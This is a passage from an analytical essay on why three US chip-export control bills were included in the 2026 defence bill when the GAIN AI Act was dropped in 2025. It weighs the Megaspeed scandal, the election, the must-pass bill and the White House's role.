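Security was already part of the debate in 2025. Banks and Warren wrote to Huang about security risks before he travelled to China that year, and Banks waved the letter at him during the hearing. The quotations about markets come from a chief executive talking to investors, and those about security come from senators at a hearing on smuggling, so the difference may reflect the setting rather than a change between 2025 and 2026. Only a count of the same senators' statements from both years could show whether the debate moved from markets to security.

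### What differed between the two attempts

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Annual defence bill | Annual defence bill |
| Supporters' case | National security, with American buyers first | National security |
| Nvidia | Its chief executive had easy access to Trump and senators | Its chief executive was under attack from both parties |
| White House | Backed the effort to remove it | Added provisions but endorsed none of the bills |
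| Next Congress | No election due for a year | Democrats take over in January |
| Result | Negotiators left it out | Negotiators accepted all three |

The defence bill and the security argument were present both times, so neither can explain why the results differed, though the bills might have failed without them. Everything in the next three rows changed, much of it within a few weeks, and a comparison of two cases can't separate the effects of those changes. The measures also differ, and a legislator might reasonably support chip tracking but oppose a rule about who gets to buy first.

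Most of the bills' progress came before the accusation of disloyalty, which was the newest part of the language. Mast was comparing chip sales to arms sales in December 2025, and his committee voted in January 2026. By July, the three bills were headed for inclusion in the defence bill. Scott had approved them before anyone spoke at the hearing, so nothing said there could have persuaded him. Similar language in November might have helped to keep the bills in the defence bill, but by then legislators were also reacting to the events that language described.

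### The scandal and the election

Before the Megaspeed scandal, a House committee had backed one of the chip-export bills by 42 to 2, and all three bills had reached the defence bill negotiations. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says the bills had stalled for more than a year before the scandal, a claim that leaves out this progress. The article also says that "nothing concentrates minds in Washington like a scandal," and the Megaspeed affair may well have helped the bills survive the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed.

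The best evidence for this comes from people who hadn't led the campaign. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports after Huang stepped down, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. The Business Times reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable, and that most Republicans had stayed quiet a year earlier. Statements from the bills' sponsors are weaker evidence because Banks, Warren and Ricketts, who all cited the scandal, already supported the bills.

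The Megaspeed affair probably helped the chip-export bills more by drawing attention than by providing relevant facts. The MATCH Act restricts chipmaking machines, which has almost nothing to do with whether the Singapore company diverted finished chips. If legislators had mainly been responding to new facts, the affair should have helped the Chip Security Act most and the MATCH Act least. Yet Ricketts cited Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act, and all three bills advanced together. The bills may also have moved together because lawmakers were negotiating them as a package.

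The MATCH Act had serious potential drawbacks, and the facts about Megaspeed do not help anyone weigh them against the benefits. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a ban on most of the machines for making them could cause shortages outside AI. Supporters can answer that SMIC uses some of the same machines to make Huawei's AI chips.

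The election came five days after the first *New York Times* report, so its effect is hard to separate from the scandal's. Hindustan Times reports that lawmakers and analysts credited both with giving the bills new momentum. New members don't take their seats until January, so the election could affect the December votes only by changing what current members expected. The Business Times observes that Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms now, before Democrats with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate could write their own.

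Voters' views on chip exports are a less likely explanation for the bills' support. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but someone angry about a data centre near their home may have no opinion on selling chips to Tencent.

### The must-pass bill and the White House

Provisions in the defence bill have some protection from a veto. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending and money for the war in Iran. But negotiators can also remove a provision without a separate vote, as they did with the GAIN AI Act, so the bill helps whichever side has more influence in the final negotiations.

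Including the chip-export bills in a package of about $1.15 trillion in defence spending also hides how many legislators support each one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted Congress to vote on the three bills separately to show its concern. Separate votes would have been much better evidence of support.

Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for its last changes while negotiators combine the House and Senate versions. In 2025 it backed Nvidia at that stage. In 2026 the three bills came through that stage with few changes. The administration never endorsed the bills, but Mast said on 9 November that it had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the Overwatch Act. Officials also gave technical advice on the MATCH Act.

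The White House had not necessarily turned against Nvidia. Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, and during the hearing he posted that Congress should end its inquiry if it found nothing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back and Congress got more control over chips. No one has shown that the two sides made such a deal. Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so he could accept that part of the Overwatch Act without changing his position.

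It isn't clear when the White House wrote its additions to the Overwatch Act. If officials drafted them before 29 October, the administration was already preparing to accept the bill before the scandal broke. If they started afterwards, the scandal may have helped the bills partly by making the White House less willing to oppose them.
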